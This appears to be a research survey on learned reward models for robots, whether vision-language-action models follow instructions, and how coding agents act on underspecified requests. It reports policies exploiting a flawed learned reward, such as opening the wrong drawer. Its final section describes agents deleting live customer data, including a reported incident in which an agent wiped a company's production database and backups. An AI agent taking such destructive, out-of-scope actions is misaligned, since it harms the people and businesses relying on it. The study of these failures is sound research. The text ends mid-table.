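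They first used this reward to pretrain a policy on recorded demonstrations, then let the policy practise new tasks. On a pair of real robot arms, an hour of practice raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%. With the rival reward model that had done best in their simulations, average success rose only from 8% to 10%. In simulation, the method reached 79% success on eight new tasks where the pretrained policy had been close to zero.

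Most of these tasks were new, but the setting was familiar. The reward model had been trained on about five demonstrations of each of 15 to 20 other tasks there. When it was trained only on a large public collection of robot videos, without those demonstrations, it largely lost its ability to rank failed, nearly successful and successful attempts, and the rank correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.18. So this reward could handle a new command in the first house, but it probably couldn't handle a command it had already learned in the second house.

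The models of 2026 are larger and are meant to work in unfamiliar settings. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes general vision-language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 45,000 scored robot videos. The models score each attempt from 1 to 5. Some examples of failure come from keeping a video and changing its command. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot and the new command is to put it on a shelf, the video shows only partial progress. Other examples come from cutting videos short. Without these artificial failures, the smaller model's average error rises from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

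They tested the larger model on a robot arm in two unseen settings. The table gives success rates in per cent over 20 trials, before and after practice with each reward.

| Reward used for practice | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50 | 80 |
| Human judge | 75 | 90 |

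Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, sometimes made crude errors. It gave five out of five to an attempt that left the drawer shut and two to one that opened it. RoboReward was much more useful, although the robot still learned better from a person's judgment of success or failure. RoboReward's average error was 0.67 points across the whole benchmark, but 1.39 on videos from one two-armed robot.

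Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a reward model on videos of over a million attempts by people and 21 kinds of robot. Many of these attempts had failed and had no progress scores. Such videos are hard to use for training a model to score progress in every frame, so the researchers also trained theirs to predict which of two videos better fulfils a command. They report success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative in several uses, including practice on real robots.

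A reward model doesn't need to be very accurate to help. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that places single images on an eleven-step scale of progress. It chose the exact step 13.9% of the time, compared with about 9% for guessing, and was within two steps about half the time. Its scores still improved policies that had learned by imitation, both in simulated practice and on four real tasks, where the scores set the weight of each demonstration. *Dream2Reward* (2026) describes a reward model that needs no examples of failure in training. It learns from successful demonstrations how the scene should change next and scores the robot by how well the actual change matches.

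Language models can also help with the older problem of inferring a reward from demonstrations. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) addresses the tendency of learned rewards to depend on accidental features of the training scenes. The system uses a language model to infer the person's goal from examples of preferred and non-preferred behaviour, then uses that goal to extend the reward to new objects and layouts. In simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, this worked better than matching objects by appearance or by the meaning of their names.

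An accurate reward doesn't guarantee a working policy, though. *RoboScape-R* (2025) compares several rewards in an unfamiliar scene. One was computed by fixed rules from the simulator's physical state. It still gave sensible scores for a successful attempt in that scene, but the policy trained on it sometimes failed to lower the gripper and release the object. The only policy that succeeded there was trained on rewards from a world model, a large network that predicts how a scene will develop.

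### The same attempt in different words

A reward model that reads commands can also misread them, which brings back some of the uncertainty that a hand-written reward avoids.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) measured how rewording a command changes the score a model gives the same attempt, using 2,390 videos of real robots and about nine rewordings of each command. One model gave an attempt 1 out of 5 for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and 5 out of 5 for "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". The hardest rewordings turned a description of an action into a description of its result, or the reverse. With these, GPT-5.1 judged 30% of the videos a failure under one wording and a success under another, compared with 61% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

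RoboReward's two models did better, at 9% and 11%, although they are much smaller than most of the general models. Size didn't reliably help. The open Qwen3-VL model scored 26% with both 8 billion and 235 billion parameters. Newer general models may be steadier, but training on scored robot videos seems to matter more than general ability. Jeung and colleagues also found that, among models with similar average errors, those with more frequent contradictions chose worse attempts when picking the best of several.

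An instruction-following policy can also behave differently when a command is reworded, but that mistake affects only one attempt. If a reward model misinterprets the command during training and scores the wrong behaviour highly, training reinforces that behaviour.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In the simplest failures, the learned reward rises but the robot never completes the task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a simulated robot that had to assemble a nut, with a general vision-language model as its only source of reward. The model often marked the task as successful too early, and the predicted reward climbed throughout training while the true success rate stayed at zero.

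Measuring real success would reveal that problem. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure that is much easier to miss. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet when the upper drawer was already slightly open. Before practice, it succeeded 17.2% of the time and opened the upper drawer instead 14.1% of the time. Practice with Robometer's reward raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9 points. Practice with the simulator's own signal of task completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and had no clear effect on the wrong-drawer rate. RoboReward's model had the same fault as Robometer.

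Luo and colleagues explain this with a standard result. Suppose training maximises the reward r but also penalises the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour π₀, with a penalty of strength β. The best policy then gives each possible attempt τ a probability of

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts, even if a true success scores higher. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. The overall average was low because most failures never got near a drawer handle or otherwise made little progress.

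We can roughly estimate this effect by giving every attempt the average score of its group, which is about 0.18 for the remaining failures, and setting β to 0.5. The formula then raises success from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 23%. The measured rates after practice were 27% and 25%, respectively.

The usual test of a reward model doesn't catch this either. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time, but when the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, it did so only 54% of the time, close to chance. Lee and colleagues had found in simulation that more accurate reward models train better policies, and that may still be true on average. But accuracy averaged over all failures is a poor measure of how well a model detects the few kinds that training will make more common.

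The problem also appeared when a real robot ran the policies trained in simulation. The table shows the percentage of 120 trials that ended in each outcome.

| Reward used for practice in simulation | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Simulator's task-completion signal | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | 18.3 | 10.8 |

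The last row shows Luo and colleagues' fix. After each simulated attempt, they move every object not named in the command back to its original position, render the images again and score the new images with Robometer. A robot that opened the upper drawer then gets no credit for it. This method needs a simulator during training, but no labels.

They also showed that the problem is predictable. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. They predicted, using only the starting policy's attempts, which of three arrangements would go wrong. Practice with Robometer raised the rate of wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

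Both reward models had trained on videos with mismatched commands, which should have made their scores depend on the command, but that training wasn't enough here. When Luo and colleagues changed the command to name the upper drawer, Robometer still ranked attempts that opened the middle one higher. They recommend training on harder examples, in which a robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

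### Practice that starts from a pretrained robot

Pretraining has also changed the policy that the reward trains. Fu and colleagues' agents started with random movements, while Lee and colleagues' robot started with a 5% success rate on the monkey task. The robot had time for at least 85 attempts, so even without improving it would have succeeded about four times, giving the reward some successes to reinforce.

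The starting policy still has to be roughly right. Zhang and colleagues found that its initial success strongly indicated how well it would learn a new task, and that their reward didn't help a policy that confidently did the wrong thing. Similar wording is a poor basis for choosing a starting policy. *CLIP-RL* (Gautam and Diddigi, 2025) gives the example of "go to the red cone" in a world where objects are grouped by colour. The wording is as close to "go to the blue cone" as to "go to the red box", but only the route to the red box is useful. In their small grid worlds, matching commands to policies as well as to each other cut training time by about half.

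For vision-language-action models, practice mostly makes an already capable robot reliable. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) used it for precise tasks such as knocking a pool ball into a pocket and putting a flower in a wine bottle. Their system keeps a large pretrained policy and adds a small network that edits its actions, which takes less computation than retraining everything. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) extends this system by including delay in the training, because a large network takes so long to choose an action that the scene may have changed by the time the robot moves.

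Practice can also prepare a robot for places it hasn't visited. *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) describes training a policy to ignore visual changes such as a new texture, but respond when a target is in a different position. The robot receives rewards only during this training, so the policy has to transfer to new places without them. Compared with standard reinforcement learning, the method improved average success under unfamiliar visual conditions by 16.6% for the pretrained model π0.5 and by 9.1% for OpenVLA, another pretrained model.

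If the robot practises in the new place instead, it needs a reward there. *ROAD-VLA* (2026) notes that such rewards are often sparse, noisy or at odds with the task, and that these faults carry over to the policy. It addresses this by building a stronger teacher from the model itself, which gives more frequent guidance than the reward.

Other methods make practice less demanding. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a vision-language-action model a record of its recent observations, actions and rewards, and the model improves over repeated attempts without any change to its parameters. The policies in *Reward as Observation* (2026) choose actions only from their past actions and the rewards that followed, without observing the scene, so a policy trained on a two-dimensional car-racing game also works in a three-dimensional one. Across three environments, such policies achieved 66%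 to 95% of the performance of policies given the full state. They can then be used to train a policy that uses the camera. All of this depends on the new environment supplying the same reward, which in a real house would again require a detector.

### A comparison still to be rerun

No published study seems to have repeated Fu and colleagues' comparison using pretrained models for both the reward and the policy. In the closest experiment, by Zhang and colleagues, a policy's success rate at following commands rose from 12% to 68% after it practised with a learned reward. But that experiment compares the same policy before and after practice. The policy was also fairly simple and trained from scratch, and Zhang and colleagues expect better results from pretrained vision-language-action models.

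A proper rerun would train two copies of one pretrained network on the same demonstrations, one to output actions and the other to score progress, and then test both in the same unfamiliar houses. The policy should get as much extra help as the reward. During their hour of practice, Zhang and colleagues had a person on hand to reset the scene and confirm each success, who could have spent that hour giving the policy new demonstrations.

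## Whether instruction-following policies hold when the environment changes

Fu and colleagues' instruction-following policy could act in a new house immediately, but it rarely succeeded. Vision-language-action models have had far more training, but a high success rate in new scenes doesn't show that the instruction transferred, because a robot can do the right thing without using it.

### How a sentence becomes movement

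Developers start with a vision-language model that already connects words with pictures, and train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. They usually use data from many robots first and then fine-tune the model on the tasks it will perform. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, give the standard objective:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(a,o,\ell)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)\big]$$

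Here o<sub>t</sub> is the camera and joint-sensor data at time t, ℓ is the instruction, and a<sub>t:t+H</sub> is the next short stretch of movement in the demonstration. Training adjusts the parameters θ so that the network gives the demonstrated movements a high probability.

When a trained network is used in a new room, only the picture it receives changes. If it saw enough cups and beds during training, it may already connect "the cup" with the right part of that picture, and it can then output movements directly. The same instruction can therefore work in many rooms without further training.

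However, the objective doesn't force the network to use the sentence. Suppose that in every demonstration from one kitchen the robot puts the cup in the sink. The picture of that kitchen then predicts the movements perfectly well, and a network that ignores ℓ scores as highly as one that understands it. The demonstrations also contain no evidence about how to respond there to "put the cup on the shelf". Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, describe the problem with Bayes' rule:

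$$P(a\mid o,\ell)\propto P(a\mid o)\,P(\ell\mid a,o)$$

The first factor is how likely an action is given the picture alone, and the second is how well the action fits the instruction. In the kitchen, the network can get every demonstration right using the first factor alone, which Fang and colleagues call a vision shortcut. More varied commands in the same scene would make the second factor matter. But *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) cites an audit of robot training sets in which fewer than 2% of the instructions were linguistically unique.

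### New homes and changed scenes

In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in homes that weren't in the training data, and Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 takes commands in video games that are new to it. Such tests are realistic but hard to interpret, because a new home differs from the training homes in dozens of ways at once.

To change one thing at a time, most researchers use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. Its four suites, Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, have ten tasks each. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks in the standard version are the training tasks with barely visible shifts in where objects start.

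*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered seven aspects of these tasks and tested ten models. The table gives success rates in per cent for three of the models. OpenVLA-OFT is an improved version of the open model OpenVLA that also uses a second camera, mounted on the robot's wrist. π0 is the predecessor of π0.5.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
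| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Layout of the objects | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Camera position | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 |

OpenVLA-OFT did well with new backgrounds and lighting, but all three models did badly when the arm started in a different pose. Newer systems do better overall. The best average on these altered tasks in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) was 85.31%. In *RoboSeed* (2026), ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on ordinary LIBERO and 80.03% across 10,030 altered versions, without further training.

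A robot can also handle objects that its fine-tuning never included. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a real robot arm with 20 demonstrations of a task with a cup, then gave it commands about two new objects. It succeeded in five of ten trials with a cube and six of ten with a basketball. In four of the five failures with the cube, the robot reverted to what it had practised.

### Taking the instruction away

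The ten models lost 25.3 points on average when Fei and colleagues rewrote the instructions. Only new backgrounds caused a smaller drop, and OpenVLA-OFT lost just 15.6 points. Fei and colleagues considered three explanations for why the losses weren't larger: the models might understand language well enough to handle any wording, they might look for a few keywords and ignore the rest, or they might hardly use the instructions. The researchers thought the keyword explanation was unlikely because performance barely fell even with rewrites that replaced the keywords with roundabout descriptions.

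They then gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate on the Object suite stayed about the same, whereas blacking out all the camera images had reduced it almost to zero. They also tried changing the goal, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce in the same scene. Success fell nearly to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. This rules out the first explanation, at least for these models and tasks.

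Fang and colleagues ran a similar blank test on three models. Each entry shows the success rate with the instruction and then without it.

| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 → 83.2 | 98.4 → 98.2 | 97.9 → 10.0 | 94.5 → 85.0 |
| π0 | 96.8 → 28.0 | 98.8 → 26.8 | 95.8 → 3.4 | 85.2 → 15.6 |
| π0.5 | 98.8 → 68.2 | 98.2 → 56.6 | 98.0 → 10.2 | 92.4 → 71.6 |

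The Goal suite is different because its ten tasks all begin from the same scene, so the picture can't reveal which one the user wants. A robot that always did the same one of the ten would score exactly 10%. (Fei and colleagues reported a large drop only on the Long suite, which doesn't match these figures.)

A blank instruction is also unlike anything in training, so some of the losses, perhaps most of π0's, may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. *LangForce* (2026) avoids this problem by training a separate model without instructions. That model succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with instructions.

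### A different task in the same scene

A more direct test is to give a new instruction in a familiar scene. Zhou and colleagues replaced "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with a meaningless string of letters, and the robot still picked up the salad dressing. When they swapped the dressing for a can of soup and kept the original command, it picked up the soup. When they removed the object, it closed its gripper on empty air.

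Hou and Zhao wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes and checked in the simulator that each was physically possible. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of trials on the 40 original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones. When the object to pick up changed, it succeeded in 29.3% of trials, though rates for individual tasks ranged from 0 to 80%. When the destination changed, such as from the plate to the stove, it failed all 260 trials.

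Given the instruction "move the cup to the bedroom", the network may respond a little to "cup" and not at all to "bedroom". A reward function that returns 1 only when the cup is in the bedroom would give no reward for taking it to the kitchen, whatever the robot had practised.

A robot could still fail a new task because it didn't identify the task the sentence describes, or because it identified the task but carried it out badly. Fang and colleagues' benchmark, LIBERO-CF, helps separate these causes by recording which object the gripper touched as well as whether the robot finished. The table shows results, as percentages of trials, for new tasks in familiar scenes.

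| Model | Touched the named object | Finished the named task | Touched the old object | Finished the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |

π0.5 never touched the named object in about 69% of trials, so most of its failures began with the choice of object. But execution suffered too. Once it had touched the named object, it finished the job about 43% of the time (13.2 divided by 30.8). When it wrongly went for the old object, it finished the old task about 93% of the time.

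Fang and colleagues also removed the old object from one set of scenes and left the commands unchanged. Averaged over the three models, the share of trials in which the robot touched the right object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and the success rate rose from 20% to 40%. The models followed the commands better in scenes that looked less like the training scene, because those scenes had less in them to trigger the behavior learned in training.

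These tests use models fine-tuned on a handful of tasks, so they don't measure what the same networks could do before fine-tuning. They show how easily a small amount of narrow training can weaken the connection between a model's instructions and its actions.

### When rewording does hurt

Rewording instructions lowers these models' success rates, which would not happen if they ignored the instructions. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven versions of current models on 4,092 paraphrases of the instructions in the Goal suite. Success rates fell by 22.8 to 51.9 percentage points. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 did best, falling from 98.8% to 76.0%, while VLA-Adapter fell the most, from 98.2% to 46.3%.

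Renaming objects hurt performance most, even with simple substitutions such as "cooktop" for "stove". Changes to the verb or sentence structure mattered less. The models' average success rate was lowest, at 30.4%, when an unfamiliar name appeared inside a hint. In 80% to 96% of failures, the robot left the correct path early, which suggests that it was attempting the wrong task rather than just carrying out the right one badly.

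Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, explain how the two sets of results fit together. They tested three models on all four suites, giving each model the instruction for another task in the same scene to measure how much of its success depended on the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 depended on the instruction for all their success on the Goal suite, which was also the only suite where paraphrasing the instruction lowered their success. The older OpenVLA depended on the instruction for nearly all its success on every suite, and paraphrasing lowered its success far more.

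The blank test gives a rough upper limit on how much a bad paraphrase can lower a policy's score. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT did as well with no instruction as with the right one, so no wording could do much harm. On the Goal suite, removing the instruction lowered its score by about 88 points. Kim and colleagues' paraphrases lowered it by 33 points, while Li and colleagues' lowered it by about 10, probably because they kept the original object names.

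If a model's score stays the same when its instructions are reworded, it may understand the new words or it may not need them. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 scored 61.5%, 62.0% and 61.0% at three levels of rewording, while shifting the camera lowered its score from 63% to 29%. But typing errors in the instructions lowered it from 61% to 42.5%, so the model's behaviour did depend on the text, and its steady scores under rewording may partly reflect an understanding of the new words. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* found that the system with the highest average on LIBERO-Plus came fourth on LIBERO-Para, so coping with new scenes and with new words seem to be partly separate abilities.

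### Corrections that don't correct

All these tests concern which task the robot should do. People also tell each other how to do a task, as in "a bit further to the right". *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether robots can use such advice.

The researchers ran five models on four simulated tasks with a robot arm, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and collected the failed attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro watched a video of each failure, along with a record of the gripper's movements, and wrote a correction of one or two sentences. The researchers checked 50 of the corrections without knowing which model had failed. All 50 could be carried out, and 44 identified the cause of the failure.

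They then repeated each failed attempt from the same starting position in three ways: with the same instruction but new random numbers, with the correction added to the instruction, and with an inverted correction added (for example, "left" instead of "right", or opening the gripper instead of closing it). The table shows the percentage of failures that became successes.

| Models | Failures | Plain retry | Correction | Inverted correction |
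|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general models | 390 | 28.2 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| Two models built for instruction following | 294 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| All five, retrained on the original text | 1,046 | 13.1 | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| All five, retrained on richer text | 963 | 14.4 | 12.1 | 9.6 |

For the general models, good corrections rescued barely more failures than opposite ones and less than half as many as plain retries. Park and colleagues ruled out some mundane explanations. The retries used new random numbers and the corrections didn't, but giving the corrections the same new numbers made little difference. The extra text itself wasn't the problem either. Across the five original models, adding a neutral sentence that asked the robot to follow the instruction and succeed rescued 19.7% of failures, close to the 20.9% for plain retries.

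Advice during the task didn't help either. When a second model watched the robot and gave advice only after it detected a mistake, the general models' success rate fell from 69.4% to 68.2%. When it gave an instruction for every step, the rate fell to 56.5%. Some of the advice may have been wrong, since the second model had to write it while the robot was working.

Park and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause. In standard robot datasets, one sentence such as "put the carrot on the plate" accompanies a whole demonstration, including the approach, the grasp and the release. The network can learn from that sentence which task to do, but not how "lower" or "further right" should change its next movement. They divided 43,771 demonstrations into segments and had GPT-5.4 mini describe the movement in each segment, which produced 272,662 new instructions. They retrained all five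 models on this richer text and trained control versions on the original sentences.

To test whether the words now affected the movements, the researchers compared each model's path after a correction with its path after the inverted correction. For example, the path after "move right" should lie further to the right than the path after "move left". With the richer text, the paths differed in the expected direction in 84.4% of cases, compared with 52.7% for the controls, 53.5% for the original models and about 50% by chance. The typical difference between the two paths was 1.74 centimetres with the richer text and 0.15 centimetres for the controls.

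The success rates improved much less. Corrections rescued about twice as many failures as they did for the controls, but no more than plain retries did. One reason may be that these tasks depend so much on the scene and on luck that moving in the right direction often doesn't decide the outcome.

Park and colleagues built tasks that a robot can do properly only by following advice in the instruction. In one, a transparent barrier, invisible in the camera images, blocked one side of a carrot, and the instruction specified the open side. Every robot that got the carrot onto the plate passed over the barrier instead of using the open side. In the others, the robot had to grasp the carrot by a named end or put a spoon on a named half of a towel. Among successful attempts by the models with richer training, 35.3% and 44.4% followed the advice, no better than the 50% expected by chance. Their training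 text often gave directions of movement but rarely mentioned parts of objects or sides to approach from. The models had apparently learned how to move in response to words like "left" and "lower", but not how to follow advice in general.

These results come from one type of robot arm, one simulator and short tasks. The retraining method also needs little compute and leaves most of the language model's original parameters unchanged. Fuller training on more varied advice might work better.

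### What the words change inside the network

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked at the internal activity of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They ran each model on a normal instruction and on a corrupted one, then repeated the corrupted run with one layer's activity copied from the normal run. The effect of layer l is

$$\text{effect}(l)=\mathcal{M}(\text{corrupted run, layer } l \text{ restored})-\mathcal{M}(\text{corrupted run})$$

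where 𝓜 is the error in predicting the demonstrated movement. If restoring a layer changes the error a lot, that layer carries information from the instruction that matters for the action. Because this takes a separate run for every layer, they used a faster approximation for most of their measurements.

In tests on 10,000 moments from LIBERO's long tasks, both models reacted fairly weakly to synonyms and more general terms, and also to instructions that named an absent object, which should have made the task impossible. For GR00T N1.7, replacing a noun with the name of an absent object had almost the same effect as replacing it with a synonym. Blank instructions and reversed directions had much larger effects.

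The evidence is stronger for GR00T N1.7, where the fast approximation agreed closely with the exact method (correlation 0.946). For π0.5, the correlation was only 0.089, and the two methods gave opposite signs for reversed directions.

The strong reaction to directions may not contradict Park and colleagues' finding that ordinary models didn't move as told, because the direction words had different uses. In LIBERO, a direction usually identifies an object, as in "the left plate", and so helps specify the task, while Park and colleagues' corrections used the same words to steer the gripper. Wulff and Cangelosi also always measured error against the original demonstration, even after reversing the instruction, so their results show that directions affect the action, but not that the robot would go to the other plate.

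### Remedies for ignored instructions

The simplest remedy for sensitivity to wording is to train on more wordings. In Li and colleagues' tests, a single paraphrase lowered OpenVLA's success on the Spatial suite from 85.6% to 47.6%. After about an hour of further training on the same demonstrations with reworded instructions, a paraphrase no longer lowered success. A copy given the same extra training with the original wording still lost 32 points. The improvement carried over to phrasings held out of training, and the retrained model still depended on its instruction as much as before.

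They also tried a remedy that needs no training. Their system reworded the command, asked the policy for an action under each wording, and executed the action closest to the others. With three paraphrases this gave 53.2%, not clearly better than one. To see why, suppose that wording k produces the right action plus a systematic error b<sub>k</sub> and a random error ε<sub>k</sub>. The average of K such actions then has an expected squared error of

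$$\Big\|\frac{1}{K}\sum_k b_k\Big\|^2+\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_k\mathbb{E}\|\varepsilon_k\|^2$$

More wordings shrink the random part, but not the part of the systematic error that all the unfamiliar wordings share.

Training on new wordings can't help a robot that does the same thing whatever the words are. Fang and colleagues address this by running the policy twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerating the difference:

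$$a_{\text{guided}}=a_{\text{vision}}+\omega\,(a_{\text{full}}-a_{\text{vision}})$$

Suppose the policy would move the gripper 4 centimetres left, towards the old object, if given only the picture, and 1 centimetre left if also given the instruction. The instruction then shifts the movement 3 centimetres to the right. With ω = 1.5, the value used for π0.5, and rightward movement counted as positive, the guided movement is −4 + 1.5 × 3, or half a centimetre to the right.

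When a separately trained network supplied the vision-only action, this method raised the share of trials in which π0.5 touched the named object from 30.8% to 46.3%, and its success rate from 13.2% to 21.7%. The gains were smaller when π0.5 itself supplied that action, using a blank instruction. The method also helped on a real robot when combined with a few extra demonstrations. Across four neglected tasks with ten trials each, it raised the number of successes from 8 to 20 after one demonstration per task, and from 22 to 30 after two.

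Zhan and colleagues combined a very similar formula with training on paraphrases. On the Goal suite with reworded instructions, the combination raised π0's average from 45.1% to 65.5%, though paraphrase training alone did slightly better, at 66.8%. For π0.5, the gain was smaller, from 75.6% to 78.7%.

The largest improvements came from a test that corrupted or deleted instructions, where π0's average success rate rose from 52.4% to 82.2%. However, that average includes the success rate with a blank instruction, which rose from 25.2% to 69.7%. A robot that does the expected task without being asked is more robust in one sense, but it isn't following instructions better. The formula can't be the direct cause of this rise, because the difference it exaggerates should be zero when the instruction is blank. The rise presumably comes from the accompanying training.

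A third approach is to demonstrate several tasks in each scene, so that the network has to use the instruction. Hou and Zhao raised π0.5's success on one new task from 3.75% to 90% this way, but the model could have memorised the task. With five new tasks and one original task it reached 28%, and with those five and all 40 original tasks, only 4%. They conclude that more data of this kind won't be enough without better architectures and training methods. Their training runs were small, though, so the result is weak evidence about what a large developer could achieve by collecting such data from the beginning.

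### The right task done badly

Another solution is to have a separate planner interpret the instruction. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a system in which the planner turns any request into a standard skill and a standard object name, and the network that moves the arm receives only those. Rewording the request therefore didn't lower the system's score, which was 88.6%. But the score fell to 67.3% when the objects were in new places, because the arm couldn't adapt its movements well enough, even though the planner had identified the right task.

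Zhou and colleagues saw an extreme form of this. When they moved an object more than 0.2 units from its usual place, OpenVLA's and π0's success rates dropped to zero, and the arm reached for the old position. π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4 units. The command named only the object, but the network had also learned its position, which is close to the old complaint about policies tied to particular tiles.

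Small errors in movement can be just as damaging. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added noise to π0's actions equal to 2.5% of the maximum, and its success rate fell to 52.4%. At 5%, it failed completely. They suggest that a policy trained only on recorded demonstrations doesn't learn to recover, so one mistake leads to an unfamiliar position and then to more mistakes. They trained the policy against the most harmful small errors in its actions, and also to act the same way when the picture or the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. This raised π0's success rate by an average of 12.6 percentage points over 17 kinds of disturbance, only three of which affected the instruction.

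## Where underspecified instructions fail

Many robot policies fail because their instructions hardly affect their movements. Language-model agents that work on computers respond much more reliably to the details a user gives them, so more of their failures come from details the user leaves out. An instruction that omits a detail can still transfer to a new environment, but only if the agent fills in that detail correctly there as well as in the old one.

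### Five things a request can leave out

A coding agent is a language model connected to a program, called a harness, that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. Suppose a developer at an online shop tells a coding agent to "clean up the old customer accounts". The request does not specify at least five things.

| Omission | What the agent doesn't know |
|---|---|
| Goal | Whether to delete the accounts, archive them or just list them |
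| Target | Which accounts are "old", and in which database |
| Constraints | What it must not do along the way, such as open payment details |
| Permitted scope | How far the effects may reach, for example into order records that another team uses |
| When to stop | Whether to finish the job or prepare it and wait for approval |

Benchmarks for such agents classify omissions differently. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses four categories: goals, constraints, inputs such as files and databases, and context such as who belongs to "the team". *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines inputs and context. Both benchmarks treat the stopping point as part of the goal, but an agent can know exactly what report its user wants and still not know whether to send it or leave it as a draft.

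### Safe in the test system, harmful in the live one

The shop has a test system, a copy of its software with 500 invented customers. The developer narrows the request to "delete every customer account with no orders in the last two years" and tries it there first. The agent deletes 120 accounts and everything still works. In the live system, the same instruction covers 20,000 of the shop's 80,000 real customers, and 900 of those have store credit, worth €30 on average. The agent deletes all 20,000 accounts, including the only record of the €27,000 in credit that the shop owes.

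The request left out "unless the customer has credit". The script that generates the test customers never gives them credit, so the request selects the same 120 accounts with or without the exception. Running more tests with these customers could not have revealed the difference. Similarly, a reward function written for a house without vases contains no information about vases.

A reward of 1 for each inactive account removed would have the same gap, and an exact optimiser would also delete the 900 customers' accounts. A language model might keep them, because its training texts include many discussions of what shops owe their customers. But it would have to check the balances and relate them to the request before deleting anything.

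*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS. An agent was reportedly working on a task in a staging environment, a kind of test system. Nothing in the instruction confined it to that environment, and it deleted the company's live database and the backups. This disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

### Guessing the target

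To measure how often agents make such mistakes, Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench. It has 69 families of tasks from the routine operation of software, such as deleting old branches of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They wrote a complete instruction for each family and derived 31 other versions from it, while the files, the tools and the correct action stayed the same. The versions vary along three axes:

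- how clearly the instruction states the action (four levels);
- how precisely it identifies the target (four levels, down to phrases like "the old one");
- whether it places the operation on a contained system or on a shared, live one (two levels).

This gives 2,208 instructions. After each run, a program compares the system's state with its earlier state to check whether the agent performed the intended action, changed the wrong object, or did something broader or more destructive than the task needed. The agents could run commands without a person's approval.

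Ji and colleagues tested five combinations of harness and model. The table gives percentages of all runs. A run counts as a safe success only if the agent did what the user intended and nothing else.

| Harness and model | Safe success | Wrong target | Too broad | Either fault | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 38.3 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 32.2 | 10.5 |
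| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 1.7 |
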